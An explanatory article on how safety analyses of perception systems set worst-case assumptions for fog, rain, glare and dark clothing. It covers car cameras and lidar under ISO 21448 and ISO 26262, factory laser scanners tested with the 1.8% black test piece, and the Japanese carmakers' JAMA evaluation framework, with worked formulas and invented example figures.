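# Worst-case assumptions about weather, lighting and materials in the safety analysis of perception systems

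## What a worst-case assumption is and how it enters a safety analysis

A perception system is the part of a machine that measures its surroundings with cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that times the return of laser pulses) and works out what is there. Cars, factory vehicles and mobile robots rely on such systems to avoid hitting people. All of these sensors perform worse under some conditions. Fog reduces the contrast of a camera image, a low sun overexposes it, and very dark cloth reflects little of a laser pulse. Nobody can build or test for every possible condition, so a safety analysis sets a limit on how bad conditions can get, called the worst-case assumption, and checks that the system still works at that limit. If the assumption is too mild, the system will meet conditions that nobody prepared it for, while an assumption that is too harsh may make the machine move very slowly,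 stop for no reason, or cost more than anyone will pay.

A worst-case assumption is the most adverse value, or combination of values, that a safety analysis assumes for the influencing factors. An influencing factor is a property of the surroundings that changes how well a sensor or its software performs, such as fog density, rain intensity, sun angle or the reflectance of clothing. Meteorologists give fog density as a visibility in metres, and a lower figure means thicker fog. For a car whose forward camera must detect a pedestrian in fog, the analysis might assume a visibility of 100 m as the worst case. If the makers designed the camera to detect pedestrians in time down to a visibility of 75 m, and their tests confirm that it does, the range from clear air to 75 m is the camera's designed robustness.

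The manufacturer also specifies the conditions in which the automated system may operate, for instance "motorways and main roads, visibility above 100 m". These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines the ODD by the conditions under which a system "is designed to function", but adds in a note that "designed" here means "specified". The robustness designed into the system may therefore turn out to be wider or narrower than the ODD.

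In thick fog, a car can fail to brake for a pedestrian even though its hardware and software work as designed, because the pedestrian isn't visible in the camera image. Car makers deal with broken parts and software faults under ISO 26262, and with hazards like this one under ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits of a system that has no fault. The fog is a triggering condition, which is a condition in the surroundings that turns a limitation of the system, here the camera's limited contrast, into hazardous behaviour. Whether something is a triggering condition depends on the system. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a doctoral thesis from TU Dortmund written in cooperation with Volkswagen, gives the example of sun glare, which may impair a car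 that relies on cameras but not one that relies on lidar.

Two quantities describe how much a triggering condition matters. Its occurrence probability is the share of operating time in which the condition is present. If a car drives 400 hours a year and 4 of them are in fog, the occurrence probability of fog is 1%. (Analysts who count fog banks instead of foggy time use events per hour.) The conditional hazard rate is the number of hazardous behaviours per hour while the condition is present, here missed pedestrians per hour of fog. With both quantities, analysts can judge whether an assumption is over-conservative (worse than the evidence and the risk budget justify) or under-conservative (milder than they justify).

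### Three meanings of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" can mean the physical extreme, such as the thickest fog that occurs in nature. It can also mean the worst reasonably foreseeable value, one likely enough, judging by past cases or expert knowledge, that people expect the designer to provide for it. (Japanese carmakers have built a safety principle on the terms "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable".) Or it can mean the worst value inside the operational design domain (ODD). Each meaning sets a different density of fog that the camera must handle.

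Fog weakens contrast exponentially with distance. In the standard model, Koschmieder's law, an object with contrast C₀ against its background has at distance d, in fog of visibility V, the apparent contrast

C(d) = C₀ · exp(−3d / V).

Let the pedestrian's true contrast be 0.5 and let the detection software need at least 0.1. Both figures are invented. The camera then finds the pedestrian out to about 0.54 times the visibility. For the stopping distance there is a published formula. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, adapted it for the emergency brake of a test robot:

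d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b,

where v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the acceleration that the vehicle might still apply during that time, and b the braking deceleration. With their values (one second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s²) a vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 40 m. The camera can supply 40 m as long as the visibility is at least 75 m, which is where the designed robustness in the example came from.

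The visibilities in the table are invented as well; the distances and speeds follow from the two formulas.

| Meaning of "worst case" | Visibility to design for | Camera finds the pedestrian at | Highest speed that still allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical extreme | 5 m | 2.7 m | 3 km/h |
| Worst reasonably foreseeable value | 40 m | 21 m | about 30 km/h |
| Worst value inside the ODD | 100 m | 54 m | about 60 km/h |

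The only real advantage of assuming the physical extreme is that it requires no evidence about frequency. It is practical for some factors, such as light, because light cannot fall below total darkness and a system with its own illumination may cope with that. For fog, however, it limits the car to less than walking pace. The foreseeable value is more useful, but analysts have to justify it with weather records and an argument about which conditions count as "foreseeable".

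The ODD limit looks the easiest of the three to set because the manufacturer chooses it, but the car must then detect when conditions fall outside it. A car specified for 100 m must detect when visibility falls to 90 m, and then slow down, stop or hand over to the driver before it reaches the pedestrian. Drivers may also switch the system on in fog that the manual excludes. ISO classes that as direct misuse, whether or not the vehicle has a device to prevent it, and treats reasonably foreseeable direct misuse as a potential triggering condition. The analysis must therefore still consider the 40 m fog that the ODD excluded. Testing at the ODD limit in calm traffic is also not enough under the European type-approval rules for automated vehicles (Regulation 2022/1426). Zhu reports that these rules require tests in both nominal scenarios, which are reasonably foreseeable situations inside the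 ODD without critical interactions, and critical scenarios, which include edge cases of exceptionally low probability.

### The steps of the analysis

ISO 21448 covers the process from specifying the function, through identifying hazards and triggering conditions and testing, to monitoring vehicles on the road. Engineers choose worst-case values mostly in the early stages, and they do so more than once. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the search for triggering conditions as iterative, with results that feed back into the list of hazards and the criteria for acceptable risk. Within that loop, the work on a single sensor follows a fairly simple order.

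A worst-case assumption begins with a list of influencing factors. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues built a database of such factors, using a taxonomy in an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard. The tree starts from broad headings such as environmental conditions, branches into weather and illumination, then into rain, snow and fog, and ends in grades such as light, medium and heavy. This kind of tree captures weather better than events, which Zhu's division of difficult conditions helps to cover. She collected examples from experts and the literature and found three types: the presence or absence of something, the behaviour of something, and an interaction between several things. Her definitions give a traffic light turning red as an example of behaviour and a parked vehicle hiding a pedestrian as an example of interaction. For a camera, fog on the road would be a presence, the only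 type covered by a list that grades fog as light, medium or heavy. A fog bank that thickens within seconds would be a behaviour, and oncoming headlights that light up the fog and hide a pedestrian would be an interaction.

Zhu points out that a condition can be difficult because it exposes a weakness of the system, even when no parameter is at an extreme value. This conflicts with the idea of a worst case. In very thick fog, the system may well detect that the camera cannot see and stop the car. In moderate fog, the image can pass the self-check even though the system misses a person in grey clothes. An assumption such as "design for the thickest fog" is sound only if the hazard grows steadily with the factor, and somebody has to check that it does.

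The next step is to determine how each factor degrades the sensor, which depends on the type of sensor. In their published analysis sheet, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues consider a robot with a lidar at each corner, driving at 50 km/h along a one-way road towards a static object. In heavy fog, defined as visibility below 0.2 km, the lidar may register fog particles as objects, causing an emergency stop for an obstacle that does not exist. This is almost the reverse of the danger with a camera, which is that it misses a person who is there. They rate the lidar failure S1 for severity (light to moderate injuries) and E2 for exposure (low probability), confirm that the robot would deviate from its intended behaviour, and propose more precise detection algorithms and additional sensors.

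The row also partly specifies the assumed value. It defines heavy fog as visibility below 0.2 km but sets no lower limit. The invented camera from the table would detect a pedestrian at more than 100 m when visibility is 200 m and at 21 m when it is 40 m, and both conditions count as heavy fog. A usable worst-case assumption needs a lower limit on visibility because the next step, the comparison with the designed robustness, depends on it.

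Both the stopping distance and the sensor range can change with conditions. The sheet's row for heavy rain, above 7.6 mm per hour, covers only wet asphalt, which lengthens the stopping distance. If the water halved the available braking (an invented figure), the stopping distance at 50 km/h would grow from 40 m to 65 m, and a sensor range that was ample on a dry road could be too short. Rain may also shorten the sensor range at the same time. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues add only one triggering condition at a time in their first iteration, to keep the cause of each hazard visible, so a sheet from that iteration will not show the combined effect.

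If the assumed value is beyond what the system was designed to handle, ISO 21448 provides for changing the system, restricting the function, or handing over authority to the driver. In the example, that means a better camera or an added radar, a lower speed in fog, or an alarm.

The last step is to judge how severe the harm would be and how often the condition occurs. Severity depends heavily on the scene. A severity rating of S1 for false braking seems fair for a robot alone on a one-way road. In Zhu's example, a car misclassifies an overhead gantry as a wall and brakes with another vehicle close behind, causing a rear-end collision that injures a driver. The sheet gives no count of foggy hours to support its exposure rating of E2.

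### Exposure in ISO 26262, occurrence in ISO 21448

The letter E comes from ISO 26262, the standard for faults. It grades every hazardous situation by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, the chance that the people involved can still prevent the harm). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where a failure would matter, not how often a part fails. Analysts can rate it by duration or by frequency, according to the consultancy Kugler Maag. Duration suits faults with an immediate effect, such as headlights that go out at night, while frequency suits faults that stay hidden until a particular situation arises, such as an airbag that will not fire.

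Practitioners commonly quote the bands below from the informative annex to part 3 of the standard. A working analysis should take them from the standard itself.

| Class | In words | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredibly unlikely | – | – |
| E1 | Very low probability | Not specified | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 | Low probability | Below 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
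| E3 | Medium probability | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | High probability | Above 10% | Almost every drive |

Kugler Maag gives 400 hours as a common assumption for a passenger car's yearly operation, which puts the upper limit of E2 at four hours a year and that of E3 at forty. The classes are so wide that fog in 0.9% of driving time can fall in the same class as fog in 0.09%. Frequency and duration can also give different classes. Five minutes of fog once a month is E3 by frequency but E2 by duration, because it adds up to one hour a year, or 0.25% of 400 hours.

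The disagreement matters because the three grades together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development has to be, from A up to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that assigns these levels. For life-threatening harm that people can hardly avert (S3, C3), E3 leads to level C and E2 to level B. A class called QM, below level A, requires only ordinary quality management.

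Under the fault standard's logic, the rows for heavy fog, heavy rain and heavy snow in the robot's sheet would all be rated QM and drop out of the analysis, largely because their exposure is low. Heavy fog has S1 and E2, while heavy rain and heavy snow have S2 and E1. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues assumed C3 throughout because the robot has no backup operator. They did not compute these QM ratings, since a SOTIF analysis does not use the ASIL. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, warn against excluding hazards on this basis. Under ISO 21448, a hazard stays in the analysis when severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation. They give the example of a hands-off driving feature that switches on when it should not. The fault analysis rated it QM, but the SOTIF analysis found S2 and C2, which was enough to require an assessment of the residual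 risk.

ISO 21448 does account for rarity, but at a later point, through a factor called occurrence that it adds to the three in ISO 26262. Occurrence is the probability of encountering triggering conditions while the function is in operation. In the camera example, occurrence concerns the fog that makes the camera miss people, while exposure concerns the pedestrian who must also be in the car's path for harm to occur. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the standard describes occurrence in a note but never formally defines it. They propose adopting the note's wording as the definition, but that wording leaves open whether "probability" means a share of time or a chance per trip, so an analyst who borrows a figure from elsewhere has to find out which it is. The robot's sheet has a column for exposure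 but none for occurrence, so its E2 rating has to cover both the fog and everything else that must coincide with it.

An analyst cannot simply multiply the two factors either. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, go through ISO 21448 clause by clause and note that it requires an analyst who uses exposure to argue that a risk is low to account for the statistical dependence between the scenario and the triggering condition. Suppose there is fog in 1% of driving time and a pedestrian ahead in 2%. If the two were independent, they would occur together 0.02% of the time. But if fog tends to form in the early morning, when children walk to school, there may be a pedestrian ahead in 6% of the foggy time, and the joint figure would be 0.06%, three times as high.

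The risk from known hazardous scenarios counts as acceptable if their probability meets the validation targets set beforehand. Reichenbächer and colleagues conclude from this that the manufacturer must know how probable those scenarios are. The standard calls for reassessing this risk after release if assumptions about the environment change. A worst-case value does not help with scenarios that nobody has thought of, so the evidence for those has to come from statistical testing.

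### From occurrence to a hazard rate

The arithmetic that joins occurrence and hazard is short. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis method for automated driving, writes the probability of a hazardous scenario as the probability of the conditions multiplied by the probability of hazardous behaviour under those conditions. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use the same split in a template for arguing that a perception component is safe. They separate the rate of perception errors within each environmental condition from the rate at which the condition occurs. Summed over all conditions, this gives

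total hazard rate = Σ (occurrence probability of condition i × conditional hazard rate in condition i).

The conditions must not overlap and must together cover all operating time, so that the occurrence probabilities add up to one.

To apply the formula to invented numbers, suppose it rains in 0.1% of operating hours, and the system shows 10⁻³ hazardous behaviours per hour in rain and 10⁻⁶ per hour otherwise. Rain then contributes 0.001 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and dry weather 0.999 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. An analyst who assumes permanent rain gets 10⁻³, which overstates the total about 500-fold, while one who ignores rain gets 10⁻⁶, about half the total.

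Ignoring rain causes little error in this example only because rain is so rare. If it rained in 0.1% of hours, rain and dry weather would contribute equally to the total. If it rained in 1% of hours, the total would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and an analyst who left rain out would underestimate it by a factor of eleven. As a rule of thumb, a condition starts to dominate once its probability exceeds the ratio of the two hazard rates, here one in a thousand.

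Over-conservatism also has a drawback, which the formula can quantify. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous behaviours per hour (also an invented figure). Dry weather accounts for 10⁻⁶ of that, which leaves 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for rain. Since it rains in one hour out of a thousand, the system may show 5 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous behaviours per hour of rain, so engineers have to halve its present rate in rain. If they assumed permanent rain, they would have to reduce that rate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, a requirement more than 300 times as strict. For some sensors, a software update could be enough to meet the first requirement, while the second could make the function impossible to sell.

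An analyst who works with probabilities still makes worst-case assumptions. "Rain" in the example runs from drizzle to cloudburst, and a single conditional hazard rate has to cover all of it. The cautious choice is the rate for the heaviest rain, which keeps the total an upper bound as long as the hazard grows with the rain. Suppose the 10⁻³ in the example was chosen this way, and measurements then show that heavy rain occurs in 0.01% of hours, with a hazard rate of 10⁻³, and light rain in 0.09%, with a rate of at most 10⁻⁴. The bound falls from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, with no change to the vehicle. If one class covered all weather, the same method would amount to assuming permanent rain. Finer classes therefore tighten the bound, but each one needs an occurrence probability from weather records or driving logs (researchers have attempted such estimates for a highway pilot), and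 the classes with the most dangerous weather usually have the fewest hours of data.

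## Factory laser scanners and the darkest clothing

A safety laser scanner stops a machine when a person comes too close. It is a lidar that sends out pulses of near-infrared light, which a rotating mirror sweeps across a flat sector, often at about shin height. If something reflects a pulse from inside a user-defined zone around the machine, the scanner switches the machine off. Driverless transport vehicles in factories carry the same devices. People wear no special reflector, so the scanner must detect them from the light that their trousers scatter back, and black trousers scatter very little.

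The safety analysis of a factory laser scanner needs a worst-case assumption about how dark a person's trousers can be. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has set one for every scanner of this type in the standard IEC 61496-3. Manufacturers test the scanner with a black cylinder, so they don't have to estimate how often people wear dark clothes.

### The black test piece

The cylinder is at least 200 mm long and between 30 and 200 mm thick, and its surface must reflect 1.6% to 2.0% of the light at the scanner's own wavelength. These figures come from *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page by Acktar, which sells such test pieces. The page restates the requirement from the German version of the standard. The midpoint of the reflectance range is 1.8%, which Hochleitner (2019) calls the prescribed minimum in *safeHDDM*, a white paper for the scanner manufacturer SICK. The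 white paper gives black trouser cloth as an example.

A note in the current edition of IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) explains that the minimum reflectivity comes from people's clothing, and that a scanner may miss anything darker. The second edition, IEC (2008), already had this note. The 1.8% figure is probably older than the first edition (2001). A manual for an early scanner from Fiessler Elektronik lists a range of 4 m at 1.8% reflectance, along with a type examination that largely followed the 1999 draft standard. Some engineers trace the figure to black corduroy, which may be right, but IEC's note names no fabric.

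This is the reasonably foreseeable value, one of the three meanings of "worst case". The physical extreme would be much darker, since laboratories can make black coatings that reflect well under 1% of light.

The standard has two more test pieces because dark cloth is not the only difficult target. Acktar lists a white one that reflects 80% to 90% of the light and one made of the retroreflective material found on safety vests. Hochleitner mentions a leg in black trousers in front of a reflector, where a strong echo closely follows a weak one. A scanner tested only on black cylinders in front of a dull wall could fail in that situation. Shiny objects can also be a problem because they reflect most of the light in one direction. According to IEC, the scanner cannot detect them if their diffuse reflection is below the value for the black test piece.

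The scanner must also keep meeting the limit as it ages. Under the IEC standard, an increase in the minimum detectable reflectivity counts as a deterioration. In the simpler of the two device types the standard covers, a single fault that causes such an increase must lock the machine out by the next periodic test. A scanner with a rotating mirror can check itself by measuring a reference object outside the detection zone.

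### Why dark cloth shortens the range

Suppose that the whole laser spot lands on the trousers. The cloth scatters a fraction ρ of the pulse, its reflectance, over the half-space in front of it. The receiver has an opening of area A and catches a share of this light that shrinks with the square of the distance d. For a matt surface facing the scanner in clear air, and ignoring losses in the optics,

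P_received = P_sent · ρ · A / (πd²).

The scanner needs some minimum power P_min to tell an echo from noise. Setting the received power equal to that minimum gives the range:

d_max = √(P_sent · ρ · A / (π · P_min)).

A scanner's detection range grows with the square root of the target's reflectance. It can detect a 1.8% target out to √(1.8/10) ≈ 42% of the distance at which it can detect a 10% target. The tolerance on the test piece's reflectance matters less. A scanner that only just detects a 2.0% cylinder at 5 m would detect a 1.6% cylinder out to about 4.5 m.

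All else being equal, a scanner would need 5.6 times the laser power to detect cloth that reflects 1.8% of the light from as far away as cloth that reflects 10%. Hochleitner notes that a large increase in power is usually not feasible because of the available components and laser eye-safety rules.

The square-root rule fails once the spot is wider than the leg, because part of the light then misses. For a long thin cylinder, the received power falls with the cube of the distance, so the range grows only with the cube root of the reflectance and the 42% becomes 56%. Scanner designers mostly avoid this case. In an example design from IEC, one complete beam hits the test piece even at the maximum distance, which requires the centres of neighbouring beams to be no more than half the test piece's diameter apart.

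The old Fiessler scanner allows a rough check of the rule. Its protective field, the zone that stops the machine, reaches 4 m at a reflectance of 1.8%, and its warning field reaches 15 m at 20%. The rule predicts 4 × √(20/1.8) = 13.3 m for the warning field, which is fairly close to the actual 15 m. The geometry may explain the difference. The scanner measures every half a degree and has to detect objects 70 mm in diameter. At 4 m, neighbouring beams are 35 mm apart, half the object's diameter. The beam spacing may therefore have set the 4 m limit, with some optical range to spare. In that case, a milder assumption about clothing would not have enlarged the protective field.

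### How many people dress that darkly?

There is little evidence on how the darkest clothing affects factory laser scanners. The effect depends on the clothing's reflectance at the scanner's wavelength, which nobody can judge by eye. According to a National Academies text on the solar heat load of military clothing, the fabrics under consideration generally reflect infrared better than visible light, contrary to a widespread belief, and the dyes largely set the limits. Trousers that look black may therefore reflect a scanner's laser light fairly well, but pigments such as carbon black also absorb near-infrared light.

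This indirect evidence suggests that 1.8% is rare even among black clothes, though within the range of what people wear. The National Academies text covers the infrared part of sunlight as a whole, and Hochleitner's black trouser cloth is an example without a published measurement. Neither source gives the share of workers whose clothes fall below the limit, which an analyst would need to call the assumption over-conservative or under-conservative.

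The share of work trousers that reflect less than 1.8% would be fairly easy to measure. If a survey of 300 randomly chosen pairs found none, the true share would be under 1% with 95% confidence. The survey would have to use the scanner's wavelength, because a cloth that passes at one end of the permitted range may fail at the other. IEC allowed 820 to 946 nm in 2008 and now allows up to 1,100 nm. A factory can also control some of the clothing by issuing it, though not what visitors wear. Carmakers choosing target materials for road lidar have no such control over pedestrians' clothing.

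### What the caution costs

The size of the protected zone depends first on how quickly the machine stops. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, has long used the formula

S = K · T + C,

where S is the separation distance between the edge of the zone and the danger, K the speed at which a person walks (1.6 m/s), T the total stopping time of scanner and machine, and C an allowance for reaching over the zone. DGUV's *Stationäre Absicherung mit LSC*, guidance from the German accident insurers, sets C at 120 cm for a beam at foot height and 85 cm for a beam at 87.5 cm. ISO revised the standard in 2024, so a real installation should follow the new text.

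With a total stopping time of 0.5 s, a beam at foot height and an allowance of 0.1 m for the scanner's measuring error (the time and the allowance are invented), the zone must extend at least 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.1 m from the danger. Reflectance determines how far the scanner can reach, and so which machines it can protect, but does not appear in the formula. The table below shows this effect for an invented scanner that reaches 5 m on a 1.8% target, is mounted at the danger point and is limited only by the strength of the echo.

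| Darkest clothing assumed | Range compared with a 10% target | Range of the invented scanner | Longest total stopping time it can protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 30% | 3.5 m | 1.4 s |
| 1.8% | 42% | 5.0 m | 2.3 s |
| 4% | 63% | 7.5 m | 3.8 s |
| 10% | 100% | 11.8 m | 6.6 s |

For a press that stops in half a second, any of the four assumptions would be adequate. The choice matters more for vehicles and for heavy machines that take longer to stop. With a scanner range of 5 m, a driverless truck that has a response time of 0.5 s, brakes at 1 m/s² and needs a margin of 0.3 m (again, invented figures) could drive at up to 2.6 m/s. If IEC halved the assumed reflectance, the same truck would have to slow to 2.1 m/s.

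High sensitivity also causes false stops. Hochleitner writes that a scanner has to be very sensitive to detect black cloth but should also ignore dust in the air and on its front window, and that this is harder for older scanners with analogue electronics as the dust gets thicker. With a fixed detection threshold, a puff of dust half a metre away has to scatter only 0.018% of the pulse to produce the same echo as black trousers at 5 m, because of the inverse-square law.

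One remedy is to wait for several detections in a row before stopping the machine. This filters out dust, but it lengthens the response time and lowers the probability of detection. If a scanner detects a dark leg in 99.9% of single scans, it will detect it in ten consecutive scans about 99% of the time. With 40 ms per scan, waiting for ten scans instead of two would add 0.32 s to the stopping time and half a metre to the separation distance (these numbers are also illustrative). The larger zone would also make the machine stop more often for people who are only walking past.

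SICK's newer scanners instead send about 80,000 pulses per scan, where older ones sent about 500, and add up the weak echoes in a histogram to filter out random ones. Hochleitner claims that this reliably detects targets with 1.8% reflectance and minimizes false stops. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, although the paper does advise against using the scanners without further thought in very dusty places such as sawmills.

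Light in the factory hall is another cause of false stops. When a lamp or the sun shines into the optics, the echo disappears in the noise, and the scanner stops the machine as a precaution. The 2008 edition of the standard includes tests with incandescent lamps, light reflected from the background, stroboscopes and a second scanner of the same design. In the 2025 edition, IEC removed or adapted some of these tests because the general part, IEC 61496-1 of 2020, now covers them. The general part also contains the current illuminance limits.

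Hochleitner also argues that people have less reason to bypass a scanner that causes fewer unwanted stops, but gives no counts of stops or bypassing. The mechanism is plausible, and some invented figures show why it matters. Suppose that 0.01% of the people who approach a machine wear cloth reflecting between 0.9% and 1.8% of the light, and that a stricter limit of 0.9% would protect them. If the extra false stops led workers to bypass the scanner for an additional 0.1% of operating time, ten times as many approaches would lose protection as would gain it.

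Users also make mistakes that no test piece can prevent. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) studied scanners on transport vehicles, including trucks in narrow aisles between high racks. Users often ignored the supplementary distance that the manufacturer requires for measuring error, so the zones were too small. The zone must also keep a minimum distance from its surroundings, because otherwise the scanner sometimes detects a rack or a wall and stops the vehicle unnecessarily. In a narrow aisle, where only a few centimetres are available, adding the supplementary distance reduces this clearance. The 0.1 m in the calculation above is the supplementary distance, and leaving it out removes part of the protection that the choice of 1.8% was supposed to provide.

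### Rain, fog and sunlight

All of this applies indoors. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the third edition, explicitly excludes requirements and tests for outdoor use, as does the current edition. The scope of the 2008 edition had no such exclusion. In the terms used for road vehicles, a scanner tested only to this standard has an ODD limited to indoor use.

Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If it affects near-infrared light about as much as visible light, Koschmieder's law gives a factor of exp(−6d/V) for the round trip at visibility V, and the received power becomes proportional to

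ρ · exp(−6d/V) / d².

The invented 5 m scanner would then detect the black test piece out to 4.4 m at a visibility of 100 m and 3.8 m at 40 m. In clear air, it would have the same 3.8 m range on cloth with a reflectance of about 1.0%. The loss is modest because the distances are short. Light reflected back by the fog is probably the bigger problem, as with the test robot's lidar. Lowering the detection threshold to find black cloth in fog would cause more false stops.

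Rain can shorten the range further, because wet cloth is usually darker than dry cloth. If soaking halved the trousers' reflectance (an invented figure), the range in 40 m fog would drop from 3.8 m to 2.9 m.

Hochleitner reports that the new method raised the scanners' tolerance for ambient light fourfold, to 40,000 lux, and describes them as almost impossible to dazzle. Direct summer sun can reach about 100,000 lux. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because lux measures brightness to the human eye and the scanner receives near-infrared light. Sunlight contains more near-infrared than equally bright light from most modern lamps.

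A separate IEC technical specification, IEC TS 62998-1 of 2019, addresses cases that the scanner standard leaves open. It covers safety-related sensors that protect people and is not tied to one sensing technology. Broadly, the manufacturer specifies the environmental influences under which the sensor has to work and provides evidence that detection remains dependable within those limits. When the specification is used with the scanner standard, IEC requires performance class C for a type 2 scanner and class D for a type 3 scanner, which has stricter fault detection.

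A manufacturer who takes a scanner outdoors must therefore choose a fog density, a rain intensity and a level of sunlight, and decide whether the scanner must still detect the darkest trousers in all of them at once. Indoors, the fixed test piece made these choices unnecessary. People may also be more likely to wear dark trousers in fog, since fog is more common in the colder months, when clothes are heavier and perhaps darker.

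## The Japanese carmakers' framework for rain, fog, glare and dark surfaces

Carmakers have to make all of these choices for every automated vehicle they develop, and those in Japan have agreed on a common method. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) sets it out in its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), a guideline of more than 300 pages for vehicles in which the system drives and the person at the wheel does not constantly supervise it. A committee from eleven manufacturers, led by Toyota, Honda and Nissan, wrote the guideline. JAMA published the first version in 2020 and added an annex on the physics of sensor disturbances in 2021.

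### Foreseeable and preventable

The framework starts from a 2019 principle of the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), where governments agree on common rules for vehicles. The principle is that an automated vehicle, within its operational domain, must not injure or kill anyone in an accident that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". JAMA treats "foreseeable" and "preventable" as two independent questions, which gives four quadrants. The examples in the table are invented.

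| Quadrant | Example | What JAMA expects |
|---|---|---|
| A: foreseeable, preventable | A pedestrian crosses in moderate fog, and the car has room to stop | The vehicle avoids the accident |
| B: foreseeable, not preventable | A pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry two metres ahead | The vehicle reduces the harm |
| C: not foreseeable, preventable | A new kind of road paint confuses the lidar, and a simple filter would have helped | The manufacturer collects such cases and improves the system |
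| D: neither | A bridge collapses under the car | Society provides insurance and other safety nets |

JAMA uses "foreseeable" in much the same sense as the first section, so the worst-case assumption lies at the edge of the foreseeable range.

JAMA evaluates only quadrant A. It regards events in the other three as accidental and expects manufacturers to handle them as well as they can. This makes sense for a pass/fail test, because nobody can write a test for an unforeseen event, and hitting an unavoidable obstacle isn't a failure by the car. An incident moves from quadrant C to quadrant A once a manufacturer has recorded and understood it.

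However, a vehicle that passes every test in quadrant A can still have a high total hazard rate. Suppose an analyst treats fog with a visibility of 30 m as unforeseeable, although it occurs in 0.01% of operating hours and the system behaves hazardously 10⁻² times per hour in it (both figures are invented). This fog adds 10⁻⁶ hazardous behaviours per operating hour to the total, as much as all the dry weather in the earlier example.

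### The careful driver and UN Regulation No. 157

To decide what is preventable, JAMA compares the vehicle with a "competent and careful" human driver, who is always alert and brakes well. This driver takes 0.4 s to judge that a situation is dangerous, then 0.75 s to start braking and another 0.6 s to reach full braking at 0.774 g. Japanese police and courts commonly use the 0.75 s figure. The 0.774 g comes from brake tests with 183 drivers who had taken safe-driving training, while 67 ordinary drivers reached 0.689 g. The 0.4 s comes from a simulator study in which 20 drivers took about 0.8 s when a car first cut in ahead of them and about 0.4 s the second time, when they were expecting it.

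UN Regulation No. 157, the type-approval rule for automated lane-keeping systems, uses the same principle. An active system may not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. JAMA refers to the regulation for its judgement criteria and describes in an annex how to simulate the regulation's three traffic scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slow or stationary one (a cut-out), or the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The automated system has to avoid a collision at all speeds and distances at which the careful driver could. To cover weather and light, JAMA adds rain, fog or glare to these scenarios.

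The meaning of "preventable" is less clear in fog. By JAMA's figures, the careful driver needs about 42 m to stop from 60 km/h and 33 m from 50 km/h on a dry road. If visibility is 50 m and a human eye needs a contrast of 0.05, Koschmieder's law implies that the driver first sees a pedestrian with the invented contrast of 0.5 from the earlier example at 38 m. The driver could then prevent the accident at 50 km/h but not at 60 km/h, so a car that drives too fast for the fog would move the accident from quadrant A to quadrant B and out of the evaluation.

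A truly careful driver would have slowed down before anyone appeared. But JAMA leaves such anticipation out of the common evaluation because it considers it an area where manufacturers compete. Its example is a lorry whose cargo looks likely to fall. JAMA probably makes up for this omission by deriving the preventable range from traffic alone and adding the fog afterwards. If so, the automated car has to match a driver with a clear view, which means it must detect the pedestrian from 42 m despite the fog or drive more slowly.

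### From "rain" to sensor physics

JAMA considers two established ways of finding dangerous conditions insufficient. The first is to drive until the statistics are convincing. JAMA quotes an estimate of about 11 billion miles for 95% confidence, and engineers would have to repeat the testing after every change to the system. The second is to sort recorded traffic and accidents into a database, as the German PEGASUS project did. Its coverage depends on how much data there is, and public recordings mostly contain images and trajectories, which often don't show why a sensor failed.

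JAMA starts from the ways a signal can fail to come back in usable form, because these are far fewer than the practically endless combinations of weather and traffic. Rain counts as several disturbances, because it weakens a lidar pulse, returns false echoes from the drops, bends light in the water on a camera's cover, and makes the road slippery. The first three effects are perception disturbances and the last is a vehicle-dynamics disturbance. The third category is traffic disturbances, such as a vehicle cutting in.

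For lidar and radar, JAMA divides the mechanisms by what happens to the signal. The echo from the target can be too weak, too strong or displaced, noise can hide it, or an unwanted echo can compete with it. For cameras, JAMA follows the path from the lens through the image sensor and image processing to the recognition software. Matrices list the causes in rows and the mechanisms in columns, with symbols that grade each impact as small, medium or great. The table gives the highest grade for five causes.

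| Cause | Radar | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain in the air | Medium | Great | Great |
| Dense fog | Small | Great | Great |
| Water on the front surface of the sensor | Great | Great | Great |
| Low sun ahead | None | Great | Medium |
| Colour and material of a pedestrian's clothes | Medium | Great | Great |

Of the three sensors, only radar works well in both fog and sun, but an even film of water on its cover affects it more than heavy rain in the air does. An analyst working from a list of weather types could easily miss this. The matrices also record whether each cause leads to missed objects, false ones or both. The grades rank the causes but have no units, so they can't be used in calculations. They appear to be expert judgements, and the lidar matrix has question marks instead of grades for a frozen road.

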